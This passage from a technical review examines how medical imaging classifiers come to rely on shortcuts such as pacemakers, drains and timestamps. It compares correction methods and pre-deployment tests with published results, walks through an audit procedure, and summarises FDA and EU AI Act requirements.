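Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that a biased network has already learned to detect the disease but gives the shortcut too much weight in its last layer. DFR retrains only that layer, on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group.

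| Correction | What it changes | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or editing images | Training data | Which images contain the shortcut |
| RRR | Training loss | An outline of the artefact in each affected image |
| P-ClArC and rP-ClArC | Activations in one layer | Which images in a sample contain the artefact |
| RR-ClArC | Training loss | Which images in a sample contain the artefact |
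| CFKD | Training data | A diagnosis for each counterfactual image |
| Group DRO | Weight of each group in training | The group of every training and validation image |
| DFR | Last layer | The groups for a small balanced set |

### Corrections for planted shortcuts

Pahde and colleagues tested RRR and the three ClArC methods on the models with planted shortcuts described earlier. They measured each model's accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with the artefact added to all of them. The uncorrected models had the same extra training as the others, but without a penalty. These are the results for ResNet50, with the clean figure first:

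| Correction | Skin photographs, black border | Digestive tract, timestamp | Chest X-rays, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.44 |
| RRR, true outlines | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.97 / 0.82 | not tested |
| P-ClArC | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| rP-ClArC | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.79 |

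The figures come from the preprint of a paper that Pahde and colleagues published in the journal *Machine Learning* in August 2025.

RR-ClArC almost closed the gap for the timestamp and brightness shortcuts, and closed most of it for the black border. The brightness result is especially useful because RRR can't correct that shortcut.

Plain P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images of the digestive tract by 14 points, although Pahde and colleagues write that all the corrections kept accuracy on clean images high. In another network, VGG16, it cut accuracy on clean skin photographs from 0.85 to 0.42, below the same model's 0.58 on photographs with the border. The reactive version brought accuracy on clean photographs back up to 0.84, but accuracy on those with the border stayed about the same (0.59). As in the worked example, the reactive version protects clean images by leaving them unchanged,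 but images with the artefact still lose valid evidence.

The best method also depended on the network. In VGG16, RRR raised accuracy on skin photographs with the border to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for RR-ClArC. RRR did nearly as well with masks drawn automatically from concept vectors as with the true outlines, scoring 0.70 to 0.73. The automatic masks covered little more than the border's edge, but the models mostly responded to that edge, so penalising it may have been enough.

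The ClArC methods barely helped the vision transformer. Its accuracy on skin photographs with the border was 0.27 before correction and 0.30 or 0.31 afterwards. For timestamps, accuracy stayed at 0.42 or 0.43, and for brightness it rose from 0.25 to no more than 0.32. RRR did better, with 0.59 for the border and 0.54 for timestamps, but both were still far below the model's accuracy on clean images.

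### Does the explanation improve when the model does?

A developer who checks a correction by looking at the explanation again could wrongly conclude that it worked. RR-ClArC reduced the transformer's average sensitivity along the border's concept vector from 1.47 to 0.00, a perfect result on that measure, but the model still misclassified most photographs with a border.

One likely reason is that the transformer represents the border in several directions and RR-ClArC blocked only one. Fel and colleagues allowed for this in their chest-drain experiment by penalising up to eight directions. Alternatively, the concept vector may have been inaccurate. A penalty along the wrong direction leaves the shortcut in place and may suppress something useful.

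The measures can also miss a real improvement. In the ECG model, P-ClArC cut false alarms caused by the planted signal from 43% to 2%, but the TCAV score, which should move towards 0.5 as a model stops using a concept, moved slightly further from 0.5. RRR reduced the same false alarms to 32%, but the share of the heatmap's relevance on the planted signal rose from 48% to 57%.

A more reliable check is to add the artefact to clean images and see whether the diagnoses change. Pahde and colleagues also did this, which was easy because they had planted the artefacts themselves. Adding a realistic pacemaker or chest drain requires an image generator, which carries risks.

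The penalties also need tuning, because one that is too weak has no effect and one that is too strong harms other things the model has learned. Pahde and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, λ, for each model based on results on validation images. The best values for RR-ClArC ranged from 10 to 5 trillion, so a value that worked on one model gives little guidance for the next.

### A comparison with very little data

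Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, Group DRO and DFR under harder conditions. They reasoned that medical datasets are often small and that the validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. They used five collections, two of them medical:

- Squares: computer-drawn images in which the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
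- CelebA Smiling: photographs of faces, with a watermark whose opacity predicts whether the person is smiling.
- CelebA Blond: photographs of faces in which the person's sex predicts whether their hair is blond.
- Camelyon17: tissue slides with or without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals with different colour tints.
- Follicles: 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles at an early or a growing stage, in which the size of the follicle is the shortcut.

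They made two versions of each of the first four collections. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, images with and without the shortcut were split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a rare group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation. They used the Follicles collection as it was, so it is the only test with a natural imbalance.

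The Follicles shortcut is also less clear-cut than a timestamp. Growing follicles tend to be larger, so the link between size and growth exists outside the dataset. Size is still a spurious feature because the proper criterion is the arrangement of the cells around the follicle.

Ordinary validation can greatly overstate how well an uncorrected model performs. The uncorrected model for symmetric Camelyon17 classified 99% of its validation images correctly, but on a balanced test set its average-group accuracy was 55.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%.

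Here is the average-group accuracy after each correction, in per cent, when the methods that needed group labels had the true ones:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
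| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine rows. Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally beat the others and that CFKD is the most consistent.

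On the medical images, this conclusion is much weaker. Averaged over the last three rows, CFKD scored 79.3% and Group DRO 77.6%, and on asymmetric Camelyon17 CFKD made no difference at all. The worst-group accuracies are less favourable still:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
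| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

CFKD's average here is 49.6%, the lowest of the five corrections, and Group DRO's is 65.4%, the highest. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD reduced worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender chose among versions of the other models by average-group accuracy, so they were not trying to maximise worst-group accuracy. But a hospital that wants to protect untreated patients with a collapsed lung would care most about the worst group.

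Small differences in these tables mean little. Delzer and Bender corrected one starting network per dataset version, so the figures don't show how much the results would vary with a different starting network, and the Follicles test set has only about 150 images. The large gains on symmetric Camelyon17 are more convincing because its test set has 1,700 images in each group.

### Labels from SpRAy

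A hospital that has just discovered a shortcut won't have group labels. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps or internal relevance scores. They got usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions.

Even those labels took a lot of work. Automatic clustering almost never gave a usable result, so the researchers plotted the images in many ways and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and doubted that someone without that knowledge could have produced the same labels.

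The labels for Squares were almost perfect. For the other collections, accuracy was often lowest in the small groups, where it matters most. In symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that actually had 10, and only 20% of the 30 had the correct watermark label. In Follicles, 63% to 97% of the labels were correct, depending on the group. For CelebA Blond, where the shortcut was a person's sex, SpRAy produced nothing usable.

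In each pair below, the first figure is the average-group accuracy with true labels and the second is the accuracy with SpRAy labels:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
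| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

On Follicles, using SpRAy's labels lowered RR-ClArC's score from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, every method in the table still raised average-group accuracy slightly, but all except DFR lowered worst-group accuracy, from 42.1% to between 32.2% and 38.6%. A developer who used explanations both to find the groups and to correct the model could therefore have made it less safe for the patients the correction was meant to help.

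Average-group accuracy fell below its starting point in only one case, RR-ClArC on Follicles. P-ClArC never lowered it and also needs less computation. Retraining after P-ClArC's projection usually took a minute or two, while some RR-ClArC runs needed more than 200 passes through the training data.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

Unexpectedly, RR-ClArC did better with SpRAy's labels than with the true labels on symmetric Squares, as did P-ClArC on Follicles. Delzer and Bender think this is mainly because of how they had to choose between candidate models.

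ClArC methods have many settings, such as which layer to edit and how to calculate the concept vector. Developers try many combinations and keep the one that does best on validation images. If a rare group has two validation images, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on that group will get both images right a quarter of the time, so a search over many combinations will produce several that score 100% by luck.

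Validation still led to a worse choice of model on Follicles, even though its validation groups are larger. The P-ClArC model that did best on validation images scored 76.6% on the test set, while a version that differed only in how it calculated the concept vector scored 81.1%. When the validation labels came from SpRAy, using them to choose an RR-ClArC model for Follicles worked about as well as picking one at random.

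Developers may therefore produce a good corrected model without being able to recognise it. In CelebA Smiling with SpRAy labels, one of the 20 leading RR-ClArC candidates did almost as well on the test set as the best model with true labels, but its validation score didn't distinguish it from the other candidates. For a hospital, correctly labelling a few dozen extra validation images from the rare group might help more than a better correction method.

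### Was the comparison fair?

Bender helped to develop CFKD and the program that generates its counterfactuals, so the study is not an independent test of the winning method. More importantly, the study's design favoured CFKD. Delzer and Bender used a model instead of a human teacher to judge the counterfactuals. They trained this model on balanced data, in which the shortcut did not predict the label, so CFKD benefited from information about the rare groups that the other methods did not have.

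The substitute is a reasonable stand-in for a pathologist, who can recognise healthy tissue whatever its tint. But a hospital that had such a model could use it and discard the biased one. The results show what CFKD might achieve with a very good teacher. The study doesn't establish how well doctors would do with thousands of generated images, some of them flawed.

The comparison also put the two methods that don't use explanations at a disadvantage. DFR works best with images that weren't used to train the model. Delzer and Bender had none to spare, so they reused 32 training images in each constructed dataset. The biased models usually classified all 32 correctly already, which left almost nothing for the last layer to learn. DFR came second on Follicles, which had 93 images per group and a starting accuracy of 81.6% on them. Group DRO is normally used to train a model from the start, but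 Delzer and Bender used it to repair one that had already memorised its rare images.

Delzer and Bender acknowledge these handicaps and had a sensible reason for them, since they wanted every method to start from the same model and data. CFKD had a disadvantage too, because they ran it for a single round with standard settings but searched widely for the best settings for the ClArC methods. The study is good evidence that CFKD can work with few examples, but weak evidence that explanations made the difference.

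Other corrections use cleaner information from the start instead of explanations. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* describes a student model that learns to match the internal layers of a specialist teacher as well as the labels. The teacher learns from a small set of suitable images, so somebody still has to find images that are free of the shortcut. Disentanglement methods train a model to keep signs of the disease and signs of the shortcut in separate parts of its activations. If this works, removing the shortcut should remove less information about the disease, because the shortcut's direction no longer overlaps with the lesion's. These methods usually need labels for the shortcut during training, so somebody has to identify the shortcut first.

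### Could the model switch to another shortcut?

Neither study measured this, but there is good reason to worry about it. RR-ClArC still rewards the model for matching the labels of the original, skewed images. If patients with a chest drain also tend to have ECG leads on their chests, penalizing the drain's direction doesn't stop the model from using the leads. P-ClArC without retraining can't teach the model anything new, but any other shortcut the model already uses will have more influence on the diagnosis once the drain's direction is removed.

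Balancing the groups has a similar weakness, because it breaks the link between the label and only one feature. In very small balanced sets, new links can also arise by chance. If an artefact appears in 10% of images, a group of eight images will contain no artefact 43% of the time, and its absence might then help to predict the label.

Delzer and Bender found two possible replacement shortcuts by accident. In symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped some slides by a black bar across part of the image instead of by their tint, and the bar appeared only in slides of healthy tissue. In CelebA Blond, it grouped people by background colour. These groupings were unhelpful to the researchers, who wanted labels for the shortcuts they had chosen, but they are rare examples of SpRAy revealing something its users weren't looking for. Without labels for the bar or the background, the researchers couldn't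 test whether the corrected models relied on either.

Pahde and colleagues were better placed to test whether correcting a model for one shortcut makes it rely more on another, because their skin photographs contained labelled rulers and sticking plasters as well as the planted border. They could have tested this directly by comparing how strongly the model used rulers before and after they corrected it for the border, but they report correction results only for the planted artefacts. Their framework does include a new search for shortcuts after each correction, which could catch a replacement if the search is good enough.

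CFKD might be less prone to the problem because its generator searches for several different ways to change each diagnosis, and the teacher can reject all the invalid ones in the same round. Delzer and Bender argue this only in theory, since each of their datasets had a single shortcut that they set out to correct.

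## What else should be tested before deployment, and what do regulators require?

Correcting a model for one shortcut can leave others in place, and the explanation that revealed the first may not reveal the rest. Developers can also test how a model behaves without trying to explain it, by running it on data from another hospital's patients, comparing its accuracy across patient groups, or changing the images in a known way. Some of these tests work even if nobody suspects a particular shortcut.

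### Testing at another hospital

*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy models lose on data from new sources, using models trained on X-rays, CT scans, electrocardiograms, lung sounds and discharge notes. The 13 datasets covered 207,487 patients. A chest X-ray model had an AUROC of 0.85 on new patients from the hospital that supplied its training data, but 0.73 on CheXpert and 0.76 on the NIH collection. The average AUROC across all the datasets fell from 0.87 to 0.68.

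A fall like this does not show which cue failed to transfer, and a model can also keep its score on new data by relying on a shortcut. In the 2020 preprint of their COVID-19 study, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported that their models lost half their predictive performance on data from new hospitals, and some of the remaining performance was also suspect. In both the old and the new data, networks could detect a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If either was linked to infection in both datasets, a model could use it and external validation would not reveal the problem.

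The evidence that the models used the patient's position is stronger. Infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in both datasets. When the researchers moved the collarbones to the top of an image, the models gave higher odds of COVID-19.

External validation is therefore most useful at a hospital where the suspected links are different.

### Scrambling the image

A developer without a second hospital's data can try to estimate the loss. Ong Ly and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image at random, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the overall mix of dark and bright pixels. They then trained a new model on the shuffled images. If it did better than guessing, the brightness values alone must have contained information about the label. They used the result to correct the original score:

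estimated external AUROC = original AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

For CT scans of scarred lungs, the original AUROC was 0.95 and the shuffled one was 0.85, which gives an estimate of 0.60 for the other site. The actual AUROC there was 0.66. The estimate was closer to the actual AUROC than the original score was in eight of the eleven comparisons, but for electrocardiograms it was 0.52 when the actual AUROC was 0.70.

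The formula assumes that the original model used everything the shuffled model learned, which may not be true. Brightness can also be a real sign of disease, since fluid makes part of the chest look whiter. But in almost every comparison, the shuffled models scored close to 0.5 on shuffled data from other hospitals, which suggests that most of what they had learned did not apply there.

Shuffling can detect some diffuse cues but not others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) identified contrast and sharpness as possible shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. Shuffling preserves contrast but destroys sharpness, which depends on how neighbouring pixels differ. It also breaks up objects such as drains and rulers, so a good result would provide little evidence about whether a model relies on them.

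### Accuracy in each group of patients

Comparing error rates between groups is simple if the dataset records each patient's group. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for age, sex and race with 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from Boston. Among models trained in the usual way to detect an enlarged heart, the share of cases missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. For some conditions, the gap between age groups reached 30 points.

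Newer models have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a large pretrained model on five chest X-ray collections. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than they were for board-certified radiologists.

Yang and colleagues could close the gap for enlarged hearts with little loss of overall accuracy. Two methods that worked were Group DRO and training the model against a second network whose task was to predict the patient's group from the model's activations.

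They then tested whether the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, using X-rays pooled from five other collections. For 16 combinations of a condition and a patient attribute, they correlated the size of each model's fairness gap in Boston with its size in the pooled X-rays. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, so models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere. It was −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to give a less fair one elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and another three were positive but below 0.5. Overall accuracy carried over much more reliably than fairness.

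Corrections may still help, but a hospital can't assume that one made elsewhere will protect its own patients. Yang and colleagues found a better way to choose a model when only the original data are available, which is to pick the one whose activations contain the least information about the patient's group. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, condition and attribute, models chosen this way had smaller gaps, on average, than the models that had looked fairest in Boston.

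### Finding weak groups automatically

Slice discovery can find weak groups when a dataset has no labels for drains or cables. The version in *Slicing Through Bias* has four steps:

1. Record the activations just before the model's output for each image.
2. Compress them to 128 numbers with a small extra layer, trained on the same diagnosis.
3. Cluster the patients with the disease and those without it separately.
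4. Rank the clusters by their Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not.

The drain result described earlier only confirmed something the researchers already knew. Their study of atelectasis (partial lung collapse) is a better test of discovery. When they looked at the best and worst clusters, they noticed that many of the X-rays contained ECG cables. They then labelled 100 images from each cluster:

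| Patients | ECG cables in the worst cluster | ECG cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

A model that treated cables as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern. It would make mistakes on healthy patients with cables and on ill patients without them. The researchers said nobody had reported this shortcut before. They were not radiologists, and they did not add or remove cables to see whether the model's diagnosis changed. Patients with cables may also be sicker in ways that affect the image.

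The same study shows why a gap between groups needs further investigation. Its models detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other, and earlier researchers had looked for an anatomical explanation. When the test set contained equal proportions of men and women with drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A developer who tried to remove information about sex from that model could have been correcting the wrong thing.

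*LADDER* (2024), a later method that uses language to find weak groups, reports 50% better precision than earlier methods on medical images. Precision here measures how many of the ten top-ranked images belong to a weak group the researchers already know about, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown groups.

### Changing how much the model knows about a patient's age

Suppose that a model makes more mistakes in older patients. It might be using age as a shortcut, or older patients might simply be harder to diagnose. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed a method called ShorT to tell these apart:

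1. Give the disease model a second output that predicts the patient's age.
2. Train many versions of the model, rewarding the shared layers for helping to predict age in some and penalising them for it in others.
3. Measure how accurately a simple model can predict age from each version's activations.
4. Measure how much each version's error rates vary with age.
5. Check whether the versions that reveal more about age are also the more uneven ones.

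The researchers trained 125 versions to detect fluid around the lungs in each of three datasets. In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without. The researchers removed some images to widen this difference to 11.2 years, and others to eliminate it.

| Training data | Correlation between age error and unevenness | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
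| Original | −0.22 | Weak shortcut |
| Wider age difference | −0.67 | Strong shortcut |
| Balanced | 0.12 (not significant) | No shortcut detected |

The correlations for a shortcut are negative because a larger error in predicting age means that the activations reveal less about it.

The experiment also gives strong evidence against judging a model by its activations alone. Brown and colleagues compared versions whose activations predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the more skewed data. Yang and colleagues found that models whose activations revealed more about a patient's group tended to have larger performance gaps, but they compared models trained on the same data. Measuring what activations reveal may help rank such models, but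 it doesn't show whether any one of them is safe.

In the data for a skin disease model, patients with acne were much younger than the others. The model's activations encoded age, and its performance varied across ages. But making the model encode more or less information about age had no clear effect on this variation. Brown and colleagues concluded that the cause was probably something else, such as acne looking different in older people. Their result doesn't firmly rule out a shortcut, though. The correlation between age encoding and uneven performance was −0.18, close to the −0.22 they counted as a shortcut in the X-ray data, and it only narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

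ShorT needs the attribute recorded for every patient and enough computing power to train dozens of models. It tests a training method, so a hospital that has bought a finished model can't use ShorT to check it. ShorT also doesn't measure how strong the shortcut is.

### Hiding the anatomy

Another test is to cover the part of the image that a doctor would need and see whether the model can still make the diagnosis. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mask of truth* with 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained some networks on full images, some on images with the lungs hidden, and some on images showing only the lungs. They hid the lungs by their exact outline or with a rectangular box, which also hides their shape.

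Networks given only the area outside the box had an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam, scored 0.60 and 0.72. For all five conditions, the networks trained on full images also did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs.

Some of these diseases can be visible outside the outline of the lungs, so the researchers asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the images. The resident identified two of the 35 findings in images with the lungs hidden, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. This supports the idea that the networks used something other than ordinary signs of disease, although the resident also found many of the other images difficult, partly because they didn't show the direction of the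 beam.

The test can miss shortcuts inside the anatomy. Sourget and colleagues repeated it on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the point where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUROC was 0.68 for full images and 0.78 for the disc alone, but only 0.58 or 0.44 with the disc hidden. These results showed no sign of a shortcut. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in patients with glaucoma but not in the others, the disc-only networks separated the two groups perfectly. They had apparently learned to use the size of the disc, which is not enough to diagnose glaucoma.

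The mask may have led the network to rely on size, because a disc on a black background is easy to measure. A network trained on full photographs may rely on size less.

### Adding or removing the suspect

The most direct way to test a suspected artefact is to change only that artefact, as Winkler and colleagues did with surgical ink and Weng and colleagues with pacemakers.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that their heatmaps highlighted the markers that show the patient's left or right side, so they swapped these markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. A marker typical of infected patients raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of uninfected patients lowered them. As a control, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. Without this control, they could not have ruled out that the models were reacting to any unnatural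 edit.

### How do these tests compare with explanations?

| Method | Must someone name the shortcut first? | What labels does it need? | Does it catch diffuse cues? | Is the result a number that others can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual heatmaps | No, but someone must recognise it | None | Rarely | No |
| Clusters of explanations | No, but someone must interpret them | Diagnoses | Sometimes | No |
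| Counterfactual images | No, but someone must describe the change | None for the search itself | Sometimes | Only after a separate test of that change |
| Concept vectors | Yes | Examples with and without the feature | Yes | Yes, but it may not reflect how much the model relies on the feature |
| External validation | No | Diagnoses at the new hospital | Yes, unless both hospitals share them | Yes |
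| Accuracy by group | Yes | Diagnoses and groups | Yes, if someone recorded them | Yes |
| Slice discovery | No, but someone must interpret the groups | Diagnoses | Sometimes | The error rate is, but the suspected cause is not |
| ShorT | Yes | Diagnoses and the attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Adding or removing an artefact | Yes | Which images contain it | Yes, if the cue can be edited | Yes |
| Hiding the anatomy | No | Diagnoses and outlines of the anatomy | Yes, if they extend beyond the anatomy | Yes |
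| Shuffling pixels | No | Diagnoses | Brightness and contrast, but not sharpness | Yes |

External validation, hiding the anatomy and shuffling pixels can reveal a problem that nobody suspected, and another team can repeat these tests and compare the numbers. But they don't identify the cue responsible. Editing an artefact measures the effect of one particular cue, but somebody has to suggest which cue to test, and explanations are most useful for that. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a recent software toolkit, combines several of these approaches, including tests of a model's activations, comparisons between groups and slice discovery.

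### Auditing a model for a pacemaker shortcut

Suppose a developer has trained a model to detect an enlarged heart and wants to know whether it relies on pacemakers. An audit could run as follows:

1. **Find a suspect.** The developer looks at heatmaps for a varied set of patients. In one that Sourget and colleagues made for an enlarged heart, the pacemaker stood out, although the heart did too.
2. **Check the training data.** The developer counts pacemakers in patients with and without an enlarged heart. If they are equally common in both, the pacemaker cannot predict the label by itself, and the heatmap may be a false alarm.
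3. **Decide what would count as confirmation.** The developer might require an added pacemaker to change at least ten more diagnoses per 100 X-rays than a control edit does. Setting this limit in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.
4. **Add a pacemaker.** The developer takes 100 X-rays that the model has correctly labelled normal and adds a pacemaker to each. A second copy of each gets a harmless patch of the same size as a control.
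5. **Remove pacemakers from other X-rays.** The wires run into the heart, so removing them could alter its outline. A radiologist who doesn't know which version is which should check that the heart still looks the same size.
6. **Measure the harm.** The developer compares accuracy in patients with and without pacemakers, separately for enlarged and normal hearts.

Suppose the added pacemaker changes 22 of the 100 diagnoses to "enlarged" and the control patch changes 3. The difference of 19 is well above the limit, so the developer can conclude that the model uses the pacemaker. If the figures were 4 and 3, the heatmap would probably have been a false alarm, or the effect would be too small to detect with 100 images.

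The last step needs more patients than developers might expect. If the model finds 80% of enlarged hearts in patients without a pacemaker, estimating that figure to within about five percentage points takes roughly 246 patients who have an enlarged heart and no pacemaker.

A clinician then has to decide whether the model may use the pacemaker, since it does give some information about the patient's heart. If the developer corrects the model, it may switch to another cue, so the developer needs to repeat the editing tests on new images, run external validation, and test the model with the heart and lungs hidden. The last two tests are also worth running if no heatmap looks suspicious. Sourget and colleagues found that in X-rays without the lungs, the heatmaps highlighted areas near the image's edge for no reason they could identify.

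### What the law asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FDA did not require external validation and relied on the manufacturer's own assessment. According to *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, in its 2023 guidelines the FDA asks manufacturers to explain their performance measures and how they will handle newly discovered sources of bias and tell users about possible biases.

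The FDA's broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, recommends reporting performance in relevant groups of patients. A final version may have since replaced it. Both draft and final FDA guidance are recommendations, not legal requirements, so a manufacturer can propose another way to show that a device is safe and effective.

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. The manufacturer is then legally required to examine its data for biases that could affect people's health, and to make sure the system is suitably accurate and robust. Users must also be able to interpret the system's output and use it properly.

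Those duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the latest dates in the European Commission's November 2025 proposal. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the category in which the original Act placed medical devices. Meanwhile, manufacturers have to follow the EU's existing rules for medical devices.

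Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act requires manufacturers to test for shortcuts with heatmaps, counterfactual images or any other explanation method. The AI Act's transparency requirement is meant to help users understand the output, and a manufacturer might meet it with clear instructions and a description of the model's limits. Showing a heatmap with every prediction might not protect patients either, because biased models misled the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study whether or not they saw heatmaps. The duty to look for bias is more relevant to shortcuts, but a manufacturer could carefully examine age, sex and race without checking whether the model relies on chest drains.

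Most of each application is confidential, so there is little public evidence of what manufacturers submit. Academic studies are an indirect guide, but they show that even researchers who test a model at another hospital may not look for shortcuts. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* tested a COVID-19 model on patients from an independent hospital and acknowledged that the researchers had neither hidden parts of the images nor made heatmaps to check what the model used. Manufacturers may do more in private. A hospital considering a product can ask the manufacturer for specific results, such as how many collapsed lungs the model finds in patients who don't yet have a drain.
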